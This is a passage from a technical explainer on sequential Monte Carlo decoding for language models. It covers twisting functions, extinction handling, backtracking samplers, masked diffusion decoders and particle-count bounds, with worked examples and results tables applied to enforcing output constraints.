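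They tested this on 2,610 tasks with a small language model they had trained. Every task had a solution, because a human-written reference text contained the required phrases. The table gives the share of outputs that contained all the required phrases.

| Task | Most likely token at each step | Beam search, best of 6 | Ordinary sampling, best of 16 | LatticeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given concepts (993 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75.8% |
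| Restaurant descriptions (996 tasks) | 14.9% | 25.2% | 39.1% | 47.3% |
| Short biographies (621 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The first row is impressive, and LatticeBridge was also slightly faster than drawing 16 ordinary samples on all three kinds of task. It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from splitting, because the proposal also favored tokens that begin phrases from the source data, an advantage the other methods didn't have. Alpay and Kilictas regard splitting as a way to direct the search rather than as an exact sampler, because the extra copies change the distribution of the outputs.

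The tests also show that the ESS is a poor indicator of validity. Between the concept sentences and the biographies, the average ESS fell modestly, from 57 to 45 out of 96, but the average share of the weight on texts that contained every phrase fell from 78% to 3%.

The main limitation of splitting for safety is that it needs a measure of progress. A requirement to include three phrases provides one, because a text with two of them is closer to meeting it than a text with none. A prohibition usually provides no such measure, because a text complies fully until it mentions the forbidden subject, and counting words can't show whether it is about to. A prohibition would need an estimate of future risk, which a twisting function is meant to provide.

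### What to return after extinction

If every particle has failed, the decoder can return nothing, start again, or return the least bad text it has. For the A/B example with four particles and a check only at the end, the results are:

| Response to extinction | Requests that get an invalid text | Requests that get no text |
|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 0% | 66% |
| Restart, up to ten runs in total | 0% | 1.5% |
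| Return the least bad text | 66% | 0% |

Returning the least bad text gives up validity. Returning nothing preserves it, and so does restarting, because each new run has the same final check. Restarting takes more time, about three runs on average here, and without a limit it would continue forever on a prompt that has no valid output. It also doesn't fix the fidelity errors caused by a small population.

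When none of LatticeBridge's outputs contains all the required phrases, it returns one with as many as possible. By the success rates above, 24% of its concept sentences, 53% of its restaurant descriptions and 98% of its biographies were missing at least one phrase. Returning incomplete text is sensible for a writing aid, since a restaurant description that leaves out the price range is still useful. It makes much less sense for a safety rule, because if every candidate database command deletes a protected table, returning the one that deletes the fewest still breaks the rule.

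Developers can also return a fixed message, such as a short refusal, after extinction. If the message passes the checker, the user gets a valid reply, although it doesn't follow the conditional distribution and probably doesn't help. The message shouldn't say that the request is impossible, because all the particles can fail even when valid outputs are fairly common.

Software libraries handle extinction differently. Pyro, a general-purpose library for probabilistic programming, stops with the error "Failed to find feasible hypothesis" when every weight is zero. probcomp's *smc standard* documents the equivalent function in a library made for language models, and that function's code doesn't check for this case. By default, it resamples when the ESS falls below half the number of particles, and at the end it returns all the particles with their weights. If every weight is zero, rescaling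 the weights amounts to dividing zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with the threshold returns false, so the function skips resampling and returns a full list of failed texts without raising an error. A program that then picks the text with the highest weight will get an invalid one, because all the weights are zero.

An example from GenLM, the library that grew out of Loula and colleagues' work, uses 10 particles and the same threshold of one half. The result lists each distinct text with its share of the total weight, and in the sample output a single text has all the weight. These shares are undefined if the total weight is zero. With either language model library, a developer who needs validity should confirm that the chosen text has a positive weight and run the checker on the finished text before releasing it.

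## How much do twisting functions help?

A twisting function scores a partial text by its estimated chance of ending valid. The best possible twisting function, ψ*, is the exact chance, which the first section called h. In the A/B example, ψ* is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

Zhao and colleagues derive a recursion for it. On a finished text, ψ* equals b(y), so it is 1 or 0. On any shorter text, it is the average of its values one token later, summed over all possible next tokens:

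ψ*(text) = Σ p(token | text) × ψ*(text with the token)

This is the law of total probability. Before the first token of the A/B example, it gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, which is Z. Working backward from the finished texts would give every value, but there are far too many texts, so in practice nearly every twist is an approximation.

### What a perfect twist would do

Suppose a decoder draws each token with the correct probability from the first section:

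p(token | text) × ψ*(text with the token) / ψ*(text)

The recursion ensures that these probabilities sum to one. When they are multiplied over a whole output, each ψ* in a numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving p(y) b(y) / Z, which is the conditional distribution g. A single particle therefore samples from g exactly, without resampling. It also never reaches a dead end, because any token that makes a valid ending impossible has a ψ* of zero.

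*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much computation twisting could save. A model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the rule bans c. Drawing whole 100-letter texts until one passes takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average. With the exact twist, a decoder can draw one letter at a time and redraw only the rejected letters, which takes about 150 draws in all. Masking c would work equally well here, because a and b are equally likely to lead to a text that passes. The twist matters when the permitted tokens differ in that likelihood, as A and B do.

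### Weights or proposal?

A twist can act in the weights, where it affects which particles survive after they draw their tokens, and in the proposal, where it changes which tokens they draw. The table shows how often four particles go extinct in the A/B example, with everything after the first token treated as a single second step. The rough twist is the earlier one that scores A at 0.1, which is ten times too high.

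| Use of the twist | Runs that end in extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Exact twist in the weights only | 63% |
| Rough twist in the proposal, first step only | 9% |
| Exact twist in the proposal, first step only | 0.1% |
| Exact twist in the proposal, both steps | 0% |

Even the exact twist barely helps when used in the weights, because most runs still never draw a B. Reducing extinction to one run in 1,000 would take 60 particles with it, compared with 67 without any twist. The rough twist helps far more when used in the proposal, where it makes A and B equally likely.

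This example is unfavorable to weighting because so much depends on one early token. When the risk builds up gradually, copying the better particles at every step helps much more. Even so, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that SMC with a perfect twist and the plain model as its proposal needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of the output's length.

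Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with a hard threshold. They conditioned a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories on producing a story that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. This is the reverse of a safety rule, and is useful for finding rare failures. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and drawing stories from the model and weighting them only at the end generally found none that met the threshold. SMC with a learned twist in the weights eventually sampled almost exactly from the target. Putting the same twist in the proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

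Using a twist in the proposal requires a score for every possible next token. Zhao and colleagues use a network that scores the whole vocabulary at once. At the last token, the exact proposal would require running the real checker on every candidate, which is too slow when the checker is another neural network. They use the learned score there too and correct the weights afterward, which means a particle can still fail at the end.

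### Learning a twist

Researchers working on mathematical reasoning often call a learned twist a process reward model, a process verifier or a value function. There are several ways to train one.

The most direct way to learn a twisting function is regression. A developer samples outputs from the model, runs the checker, and labels every prefix of an output 1 if the output passed and 0 if it failed. A network then learns to predict the label from the prefix. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its prediction approaches the average label for each prefix, which is ψ*. FUDGE, a 2021 method, treats the same task as classification. This approach is weaker when valid outputs are rare, as they may be. Only 0.4% of the SQLite files passed, and at that rate a network that always predicts zero is right 99.6% of the time.

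Another approach, borrowed from reinforcement learning, trains the network to satisfy the recursion by matching each prefix's score to the average score one token later. The checker's result is used directly only at the last token, so training has to propagate it back to earlier prefixes.

SIXO, a density-ratio method, trains a classifier to tell prefixes of valid outputs from prefixes of ordinary ones. In the A/B example, B begins 10/11 of the valid outputs and 1/10 of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 9.09. The ratio for A is 0.101. B's ratio is 90 times A's, and ψ* is also 90 times as large for B (0.9) as for A (0.01). The classifier therefore recovers ψ* up to a constant factor, which is enough for decoding.

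Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning, raises the scores of prefixes taken from valid outputs and lowers the scores of prefixes that are likely under the current twist. It minimizes a divergence that heavily penalizes giving too little probability to prefixes of valid outputs. They chose this divergence hoping to avoid a twist that prunes good texts early. When exact valid samples are too rare to collect, the method runs SMC with the current twist and weights the results by the real checker.

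They compared these methods on three tasks with soft targets: toxic stories, one-star reviews, and 15-token passages that had to lead into a given 10-token continuation. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the proposal, where lower is better. At a divergence of 1.07, a typical output from the target is about three times as likely under the target as under the proposal. At 8.87, it is about 7,000 times as likely.

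| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Recursion | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Density ratio (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Classification (FUDGE) | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Fine-tuning toward the target (DPG) | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

The contrastive method did best on the first two tasks, but only narrowly on toxic stories, and DPG did best on the third. So a learned twist has no clear advantage over fine-tuning for producing one good sample. Its advantage is that it also supplies the scores for SMC, which can correct the remaining error with more particles.

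Training a twisting function gets harder as valid outputs get rarer. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) used the same story model and raised the toxicity score to the tenth power, so rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories. With so little signal, they had trouble learning a good twist using contrastive learning and a small network.

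Their remedy is self-distillation. They generate stories by SMC with the current twist, fine-tune the model on those stories, and train a new twist for the fine-tuned model. Useful examples are more common in this training because the fine-tuned model is already closer to the target. The new weights correct for the fine-tuning, so the target stays the same. The first round improved the divergence from 7.971 to 7.030, but the second lowered it only to 7.016. The refined versions also needed fewer particles to produce highly toxic stories. Even so, a divergence of 7.016 still corresponds to a typical factor of about 1,100.

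*Sampling for Quality* avoids training by estimating the optimal twist during generation. These estimates are noisy when valid endings are rare. If a decoder estimated ψ* by completing each prefix ten times, 90% of the time none of the completions of A would be valid, and the decoder might treat A as having no valid endings.

### Two errors at a hard boundary

With a soft target, a poor twist only makes sampling less efficient. A hard constraint also divides prefixes into those that still have a valid ending and those that don't. A twist may be zero only for prefixes with no valid ending. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* formally requires this. A learned twist can err either way, by assigning zero to a prefix that has a valid ending or a positive value to one that has none.

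If a twisting function gives a positive score to a prefix that has no valid completion, resampling can waste particles on it. Suppose that half of 32 particles share such a prefix, scored at 0.9, while the other half share a prefix that can be completed validly and is correctly scored at 0.09. Resampling leaves about three particles on the second prefix on average, and in 5% of runs it leaves none. The final check still stops every invalid text, so the error may cause a run to return nothing, but it can't cause an invalid text to be returned.

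A near-zero score on a sound prefix is harder to notice. Suppose the twist in the A/B proposal is exact except that it scores A at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Each particle then starts with A about once in 1,000 draws instead of once in 11. A valid A text gets 100 times the weight of a B text to compensate, but with 32 particles, 97% of runs contain no A. Only about 2.4% of the returned texts start with A, compared with 9.1% under g. Nothing in a run without an A reveals the problem, because every output is valid, the effective sample size is a perfect 32, and the estimate of Z is 0.090, close to the true 0.099.

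For a safety rule, the missing outputs could be important. A twist trained to avoid instructions for making toxic gas might score "Never mix bleach with" near zero, although the sentence will probably end as a useful warning. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum score for any prefix that hasn't been proven to lead only to violations, but this will waste more particles on prefixes that end in violations.

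### How small errors compound

Small errors in a twist at each token can add up to a large error over a long output. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with the three-letter model. Suppose the twist overestimates the score of every permitted text ending in "a" by a factor of 1 + ε. A single particle guided by this twist never writes "c", so all its outputs are valid, but it writes "a" slightly too often. They prove that the total variation distance between its output distribution and g grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of tokens, until it reaches a constant level.

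With an error of 10%, the particle chooses the letter "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance is 0.02 for one letter, 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. At 10,000 letters, counting the a's would almost always reveal which outputs came from the faulty sampler.

SMC weights correct this error exactly, because they penalize each extra *a*. But without resampling, the weights would become so uneven after 1,000 letters that only about a tenth of the particles would count. Resampling slows this but introduces the shared ancestry described earlier. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that a single guided particle without correction can't become arbitrarily accurate unless its twist is perfect. They measure a twist's error by how far it departs from the recursion at each step. The number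 of particles needed depends heavily on that error, as the next section explains.

Errors in a twist don't compound if it satisfies the recursion exactly but is the optimal twist for a slightly different target. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the final error is then no larger than the difference between the targets would suggest. But there is no particular reason to expect a network trained by regression to satisfy the recursion.

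A twist can also fail because its information arrives too late. In another of their examples, the twist gives each text the score that should have gone to the text one token earlier. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same score, and the guided sampler behaves exactly like the unguided model. A safety classifier could have a similar flaw if it recognized a dangerous phrase only one word after the phrase was complete. The score could then reveal the mistake, but a decoder that only moves forward couldn't undo it.

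### Letting the decoder backtrack

Rohatgi and colleagues' answer is VGB, a sampler that sometimes deletes its last token. It walks at random through the tree of partial texts. At each step it does one of the following:

- With probability 1/2, it stays where it is. This is a technical device to make the walk settle down.
- Otherwise, it adds a token or deletes the last one. The chance of adding a given token is proportional to p(token | text) × ψ(text with the token). The chance of deleting is proportional to ψ(text).

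In the A/B example with the rough twist, the walk is equally likely to try A or B. At A, deleting has weight 0.1 and the valid endings have a combined weight of 0.01, so the walk returns to the start ten times out of eleven. At B, both weights are 0.9, so the walk finishes the text half the time. The walk therefore usually reverses the twist's mistake about A one step later.

The long-run distribution over finished texts is correct even when the twist is inaccurate. Give each connection between a text and its one-token extension a weight equal to the model's probability for the longer text times its twist. The walk chooses connections in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of that text's connections. A finished text y has only one connection, with weight p(y) b(y), which is zero if the text is invalid. Errors in the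 twists of unfinished texts therefore don't affect the relative frequencies of finished texts.

The main theorem assumes that the final checker is exact and that the twist is within a factor of 1 + ε of ψ* on every partial text. After a number of steps roughly proportional to H² (1 + ε)⁴, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the distribution of those texts is as close to g as the user likes. If the walk ends on an unfinished text, the algorithm runs again, which brings the total to about H³ steps, or a billion for a 1,000-token output before constant factors. A known modification reduces the total to about H². Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC takes a number of parallel steps proportional to H.

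The theorem's assumption that the twist is within a constant factor of ψ* is difficult to meet for a hard constraint. When ψ* is zero, no positive score is within any constant factor of it, so the twist must assign exactly zero to every prefix that cannot be completed without violating the constraint. A learned twist will rarely do this. Without it, the finished texts would still have the right relative frequencies, but the walk could spend a very long time among these prefixes, and the theorem would no longer bound that time.

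A second theorem requires the twist to be accurate only on average, over prefixes of outputs drawn from g. Its guarantee is much weaker. Outputs that make up most of the probability under g will keep at least some minimum fraction of their proper probability. For 1,000 tokens and 90% of the probability under g, those outputs can still be up to 480,000 times less likely than they should be, even with the smallest error the theorem covers. The theorem shows that the loss grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially, but the bound is too loose to ensure fidelity in practice.

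The experiments are more encouraging, though small. On the three-letter task with a trained twist, VGB stayed closer to g than a sampler that only moved forward, and its advantage grew with length. In another test, a half-billion-parameter model had to write valid test cases for a Python function. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid outputs each, the average error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the forward-only sampler. The two were about equal in the variety of outputs and the types of data in the test cases.

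The test closest to a prohibition had the same model write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". In place of a trained twist, it used a score that was zero after an "e" and otherwise depended on how many tokens remained. A forward-only sampler using this score in effect masks every token that contains an "e". VGB could also backtrack from awkward beginnings, and a separate language model judged its sentences more coherent than those from masking over a broad range of settings.

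These gains mostly required more computation. To save time, the experiments stopped each walk at the first finished text, which Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the results. In the A/B example with the rough twist, stopping there would return A about 15% of the time, compared with the correct 9.1% and the 50% from a forward-only sampler held to valid endings.

### Exact twists for masked diffusion models

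For masked diffusion models, a useful twist needs no training. These models start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order. At each step, they predict every blank separately, keep some of the predicted tokens and discard the rest. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) presents TWISTER, an SMC decoder for these models.

This method works for regular constraints, which a finite automaton can check. These include banned strings, fixed formats and many JSON schemas, but not unlimited nesting or rules about meaning. Because the model predicts each blank independently, a program can pass once along the text, track the automaton's state, and compute the exact probability that filling the blanks from the current predictions would satisfy the constraint. This doesn't work for ordinary language models, because each of their predictions depends on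 all the tokens before it.

The computed probability is exact only for the current predictions, which change once the model has filled in more of the text. Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-letter text that must consist of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b, and the model fills in the middle one next. At first it considers a and b equally likely everywhere:

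| Middle letter | Chance of a valid first letter, old predictions | Chance after the model updates | Share under old predictions | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 9/19 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 10/19 |

If the middle letter is *a*, the first must also be *a*. Once the middle letter is set to *a*, the model's probability that the first letter is *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A decoder that uses only the old predictions therefore picks *a* for the middle too rarely, although every text it writes is valid. TWISTER corrects the proportions by multiplying the weight of a particle with *a* in the middle by 0.9/0.5. Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that these corrections make SMC target the conditional distribution. The ideal twist would also account for all later changes in the predictions, but computing it remains intractable.

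Extinction can't occur in this setting if the model gives every token some probability and a valid text exists, because the proposal only draws completions that the automaton accepts. On 94 JSON tasks with six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all the outputs were well-formed JSON, and 98% or 99% matched their schema. Two earlier decoders without particles did equally well in roughly half the time TWISTER needed with four particles. The twist can improve fidelity here, but the automaton already provided the validity. The automata probably did not capture every schema exactly, since 1% or 2% of outputs failed to match, and no twist can correct that error.

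## What do the error and variance bounds guarantee?

SMC approaches the conditional distribution g as the number of particles grows, but a developer has to choose a finite number. Mathematicians have proved that some numbers are always enough and that others are sometimes too few. The simplest results are for importance sampling, which uses no twist and no resampling. It draws complete outputs from the model and weights each one at the end.

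### Sampling without guidance

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. For a hard constraint, D is −log Z, so e^D is exactly 1/Z. That is about 10 outputs in the A/B example and 250 for the SQLite files.

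For most targets this threshold is imprecise, because the ratio between the target's probability and the model's varies across outputs. Under a hard constraint every valid output has the same ratio, 1/Z, so the theorem simplifies. With k/Z samples, the average error in the estimate of Z is at most k^(−1/4) times Z. With only 1/(kZ) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches half of Z is at most k^(−1/2).

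Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants, so their theorem can require many more samples than necessary. For the SQLite files, it guarantees an average error of 10% with 2.5 million samples, but a direct calculation shows that 24,900 are enough. A decoder that only has to find one valid file has a 90% chance of doing so with 575 samples.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) find in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as Z shrinks, the estimate converges if and only if the number of samples times Z grows without limit. A fixed multiple of 1/Z samples is therefore not enough. With exactly 1/Z samples, there is a 37% chance of no valid output. They also show that a proposal whose divergence from g is D produces a valid output with probability at least e^(−D). A divergence of 1.07, which the contrastive twist reached on toxic stories, would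 guarantee a pass rate of at least 34% under a hard constraint.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes using a different measure, the chi-square divergence. This is 1 less than the average ratio of the target's probability to the sampler's, taken over outputs from the target. For a hard constraint, that average is again 1/Z, so the two approaches agree.

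However, 1/Z can grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps and a survival rate of one half, 1/Z is about 10³⁰¹. Under certain conditions, the bounds for SMC replace this exponential growth with a power of the length.

### The variance of the estimate of Z

Cérou, Del Moral and Guyader proved in *A nonasymptotic theorem for unnormalized Feynman-Kac particle models* (2011) that, under regularity conditions, the relative variance of the SMC estimate of Z grows only linearly with the number of steps. For H steps and N particles, it is at most about cH/N once N is large enough, where the constant c depends on the model, the constraint and the twist. *Stability properties of some particle filters* (2011) derives a linear bound under different conditions, but it proves only that a finite constant exists, so a developer can't use it to calculate how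 many particles are needed.

The survival example shows what linear growth means. Suppose that at every step the model gives exactly half its probability to permitted tokens, whatever the text so far. The estimate of Z is then the product of the fractions that survive each step, and its relative variance is (1 + 1/N)^H − 1. For 1,000 steps:

| Particles | Relative variance of the estimate of Z |
|---|---|
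| 32 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 |

The variance is close to H/N only when there are many more particles than steps. Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013) show in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants* that the error persists when the numbers of particles and steps grow in a fixed proportion. The ratio of the estimate to the true value then approaches a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. With 1,000 particles and 1,000 steps in this example, a typical run estimates Z at about 61% of its true value, and a few very high estimates bring the average up to the true value.

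A small variance implies good fidelity, but a decoder can also work well when the variance is enormous. In this example, the chance of extinction with 32 particles is only 1 in 4.3 million. The returned text also follows g exactly, because a particle's survival doesn't depend on which permitted tokens it drew.

### A bound on the distance from g

Golowich and colleagues bound the distance from g directly. They first prove that the total variation distance is at most half the average relative error in the estimate of Z. They then add up the error from each step, for SMC that uses the plain model as its proposal, and reach this result:

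total variation distance ≤ √(C/N) × (H + √D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_{H−1})

The coverage, C, is the largest factor by which adding one token can multiply the chance that the finished text will be valid, anywhere in the tree of possible texts. For example, a token that raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies it by 2.

D_h measures how wrong the twist is for texts of length h. SMC's target distribution at step h is the model's probability for each such text multiplied by its twist, then rescaled. D_h is the chi-square divergence of the correct distribution of the first h tokens, under g, from this approximate one. It is zero if the twist is perfect.

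The bound depends on the twist's average error at each length, so a few bad scores affect it little unless they are extreme. Earlier analyses mostly required the twist to be accurate on every text or relied on the variance. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which the variance approach fails. The twist overrates one rare path, doubling its score at each step until halfway through the text and then halving it at each step back to the correct value. Every D_h stays at 2 or below, but the variance of the running estimate reaches roughly 2^(H/2)/N, so a variance-based argument would need exponentially many particles.

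The particle counts from the new bound are still very large. For 1,000 steps and a total variation distance of 0.1, with a coverage of 2 and every D_h equal to 1, the bound guarantees success with about 8 × 10⁸ particles. A perfect twist reduces this only to 2 × 10⁸. The experiments in the earlier sections used at most 96 particles.

A coverage of 2 is also optimistic for a hard constraint. In the "mortg" example, the permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.001, so at least one of them must multiply the chance of a valid ending by 1,000 or more. With a coverage of 1,000, the number rises to 4 × 10¹¹. Golowich and colleagues prove a version of the bound that weights extreme factors by how often they occur under g.

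These particle counts are sufficient, but they can be far larger than necessary. In the A/B example without a twist, if we treat everything after the first token as one step, the coverage is 100 because a valid ending after A raises the chance of a valid output from 0.01 to 1. With D₁ = 7.3, the bound gives about 220,000 particles for a distance of 0.1, but 23 independent outputs are enough.

### When the twist is badly wrong on a few texts

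The chi-square divergence is sensitive to rare, severe errors. In the A/B example, a twist that scores A at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 has a D₁ of 8.1. Lowering that score to one billionth raises D₁ to about 830,000, although only one valid output in eleven starts with A.

Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second bound. It replaces the divergences with the share of g on which the twist is badly wrong:

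total variation distance ≤ H × √(MC/N) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_{H−1})

Here s_h is the probability that a text of length h drawn from g is one that the approximate distribution makes at least M times too unlikely. For both of the bad scores above and M = 50, s₁ is 1/11, or about 0.091. The bound no longer gets worse as the score for A approaches zero.

For a given M, adding particles shrinks the first term but not the second. The shares also add up over the whole text, so keeping their sum below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens requires an average share below about 1 in 10,000 per step. A twist that badly underrates 1% of valid texts throughout the output would make the bound useless, even though the actual distance might be only about 0.01.

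### Rejecting whole runs

Ordinary SMC is slightly biased because it divides each particle's weight by a random total. Golowich and colleagues correct this with an outer loop that accepts each run's chosen text with probability proportional to that run's estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again.

The loop works because each run's estimate times its chance of returning a given text y, averaged over all possible runs, is exactly Z × g(y). Accepting each run with probability proportional to its estimate therefore gives every text the correct probability. The only remaining error comes from runs whose estimate is so high that the acceptance probability would exceed 1.

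In the four-particle example with the rough scores, the highest possible estimate of Z is 3. Accepting each run with probability equal to its estimate divided by 3 would make the returned texts follow g exactly. But this would take an average of 30 runs, or about 120 outputs, while rejection sampling takes about 10. The loop is worthwhile only if the estimate is usually close to its average.

To ensure this, the theorem assumes that the twist is within a factor K of the correct value on every text. The number of particles is then proportional to H × K⁴ × C² × log(KH/δ), where δ is the target distance. With H = 1,000 and K = C = 2, this expression is about 630,000 for a distance of 0.1 and 930,000 for 0.001, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. In the main bound, the same hundredfold reduction in distance multiplies the number of particles by 10,000.

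A further method, SMC-RS, puts rejection inside each step. It picks a surviving text at random, extends it with the model, and accepts the result with probability proportional to the new twist divided by the old one. It repeats this until it has N texts. Each acceptance depends only on that text, so the particles no longer interfere with one another through a shared total. The bound loses both the H term and the coverage:

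total variation distance ≤ (√D₁ + … + √D_H) / √N

With a perfect twist, SMC-RS samples exactly with one particle. If each D_h is one in a million, SMC-RS with 100 particles guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, while the main bound for ordinary SMC still requires 2 × 10⁸ particles. If each D_h is 1, the SMC-RS bound requires about 10⁸ particles, so the method helps mainly when the twist is already excellent. Its running time also depends on coverage, because the decoder rejects more extensions when the twist can jump sharply.

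### How few particles can be enough

Ordinary SMC needs more particles for longer texts, even with a perfect twist. The proof uses an example in which a model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the target makes 1 twice as likely as 0 at every position. When more particles than usual draw a 1, the total weight rises, so each of those 1s gets a smaller share. SMC therefore writes 1 with probability about 2/3 − 4/(27N) instead of 2/3.

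This error is small for one token but builds up over many. At 1,000 tokens, the total variation distance is about 0.81 with four particles and 0.12 with 32. About 40 particles bring it below 0.1, but the upper bound guarantees this only with more than 100 million. The lower bound on the number of particles grows as √H and the upper bound as H², and nobody has proved which is closer to the number actually needed in general.

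Another lower bound covers all methods that Golowich and colleagues call myopic, including SMC and SMC-RS. These methods never use scores from later steps to decide which partial texts to keep. The proof uses a case where it becomes clear which of two branches was right only after a delay. All the particles can follow one branch, which is wrong half the time, or they can split between the two, which leaves fewer particles for similar choices within each branch.

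The theorem shows that log H / (4 log log H) particles are too few for some sufficiently long problems, even if the twist is always within a factor of about 20 of its true value. At H = 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.89, less than one particle, so it rules out nothing. It doesn't reach two until the output is about 200 billion tokens long. The result matters in theory because no fixed number of particles works at every length, but it has no bearing on how many a real decoder should use.

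### Bellman error

Zhu and Lu call a twist's departure from the recursion its Bellman error. If the error is ε, each text's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score one token later. They also assume that one token never changes the score by more than a factor L in either direction. For SMC with the plain model as its proposal, this number of particles guarantees a total variation distance of δ:

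N = L⁶ × H × (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

They also prove a lower bound on the computation that any method needs in the worst case, if it can only sample tokens from the model and look up scores. To get within a distance of 1/3, it must grow at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For 1,000 steps, L = 2 and a distance of 0.1 in the upper bound:

| Bellman error | Particles that are enough | Factor in the lower bound |
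|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 580,000 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 760 |

Both columns grow exponentially with length unless the Bellman error shrinks in proportion to 1/H. This is Zhu and Lu's main conclusion, and it explains why even a small error per token matters so much. The columns are so far apart that, at an error of 0.01, the theorems don't establish whether the true requirement is closer to a thousand or to 10³¹.

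The upper bound can also greatly overestimate the number of particles needed with a good twist. Suppose that every score is within a factor of 1.1 of the correct value, but the errors differ from one text to the next. A score could then be too high by a factor of 1.1 just before a token and too low by the same factor just after it, so the Bellman error could reach 21%. Zhu and Lu's formula would then give more than 10⁵⁰⁰ particles. The main bound from Golowich and colleagues compares the scores with the correct values at each length separately, and it gives about 2.4 × 10⁸ particles for the same twist with a coverage of 2.

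For a single particle with the twist in its proposal, Zhu and Lu prove that the distance from the target is at most 2Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the Bellman error. At 1,000 steps, a Bellman error of 0.00005 therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. Their formula for SMC with the plain proposal gives about 430,000 particles at the same Bellman error.

They also analyze using Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm, to correct the single particle when the twist isn't very accurate. The decoder writes a new complete text with the same guided proposal and switches to it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new text's weight to the current text's. It then repeats the process. When the Bellman error is of order 1/H, the number of repetitions grows only with log(1/δ), while the number of particles in Zhu and Lu's SMC bound grows with 1/δ. However,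 each repetition takes a lot of computation, because estimating the correct proposal at each step requires drawing a number of candidate tokens proportional to H².

### Do the bounds predict what happens in practice?

Golowich and colleagues tested whether the quantities in their bound predict SMC's actual error. They needed a target they could also sample directly, so they had a 0.6-billion-parameter model write from one prompt and used the same model's outputs under another prompt as the target. To vary the quality of the twist, they made it favor the wrong style early in the text. For example, the target might be an ordinary scene about a dragon negotiating peace, while the twist initially favored one written as a news article.

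Across 50 such twists, with 32 particles and 64 tokens, the twist's error correlated with SMC's sampling error at 0.81. A separate test with perfect twists found a strong correlation between coverage and sampling error. Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 128 also reduced the error, and SMC did better than both weighting without resampling and picking the best of N complete outputs. These tests measured sampling error with average log-probabilities, because total variation distance is too hard to estimate for text, and used Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of the coverage and chi-square terms. Golowich and colleagues note that the chi-square divergences were much larger than the number of particles, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in these tests, even though SMC worked.

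The results on mathematics problems were less consistent with the theory. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored partial solutions generated by a much smaller model. On the vast majority of problems in the MATH500 benchmark, SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions. On ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Accuracy was often higher when the chi-square divergence was larger, the opposite of what the bound would suggest.

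They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also discard some kinds of correct ones. The output would then be less faithful to g, which includes every correct solution in its proper proportion, but a student who wants one correct answer wouldn't notice. Correctness is a yes-or-no condition, like a safety rule, so the same trade-off could arise when enforcing safety. A twist that eliminates anything slightly suspicious might find a valid output more often and still have a very poor bound.

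### Outputs with a score of zero

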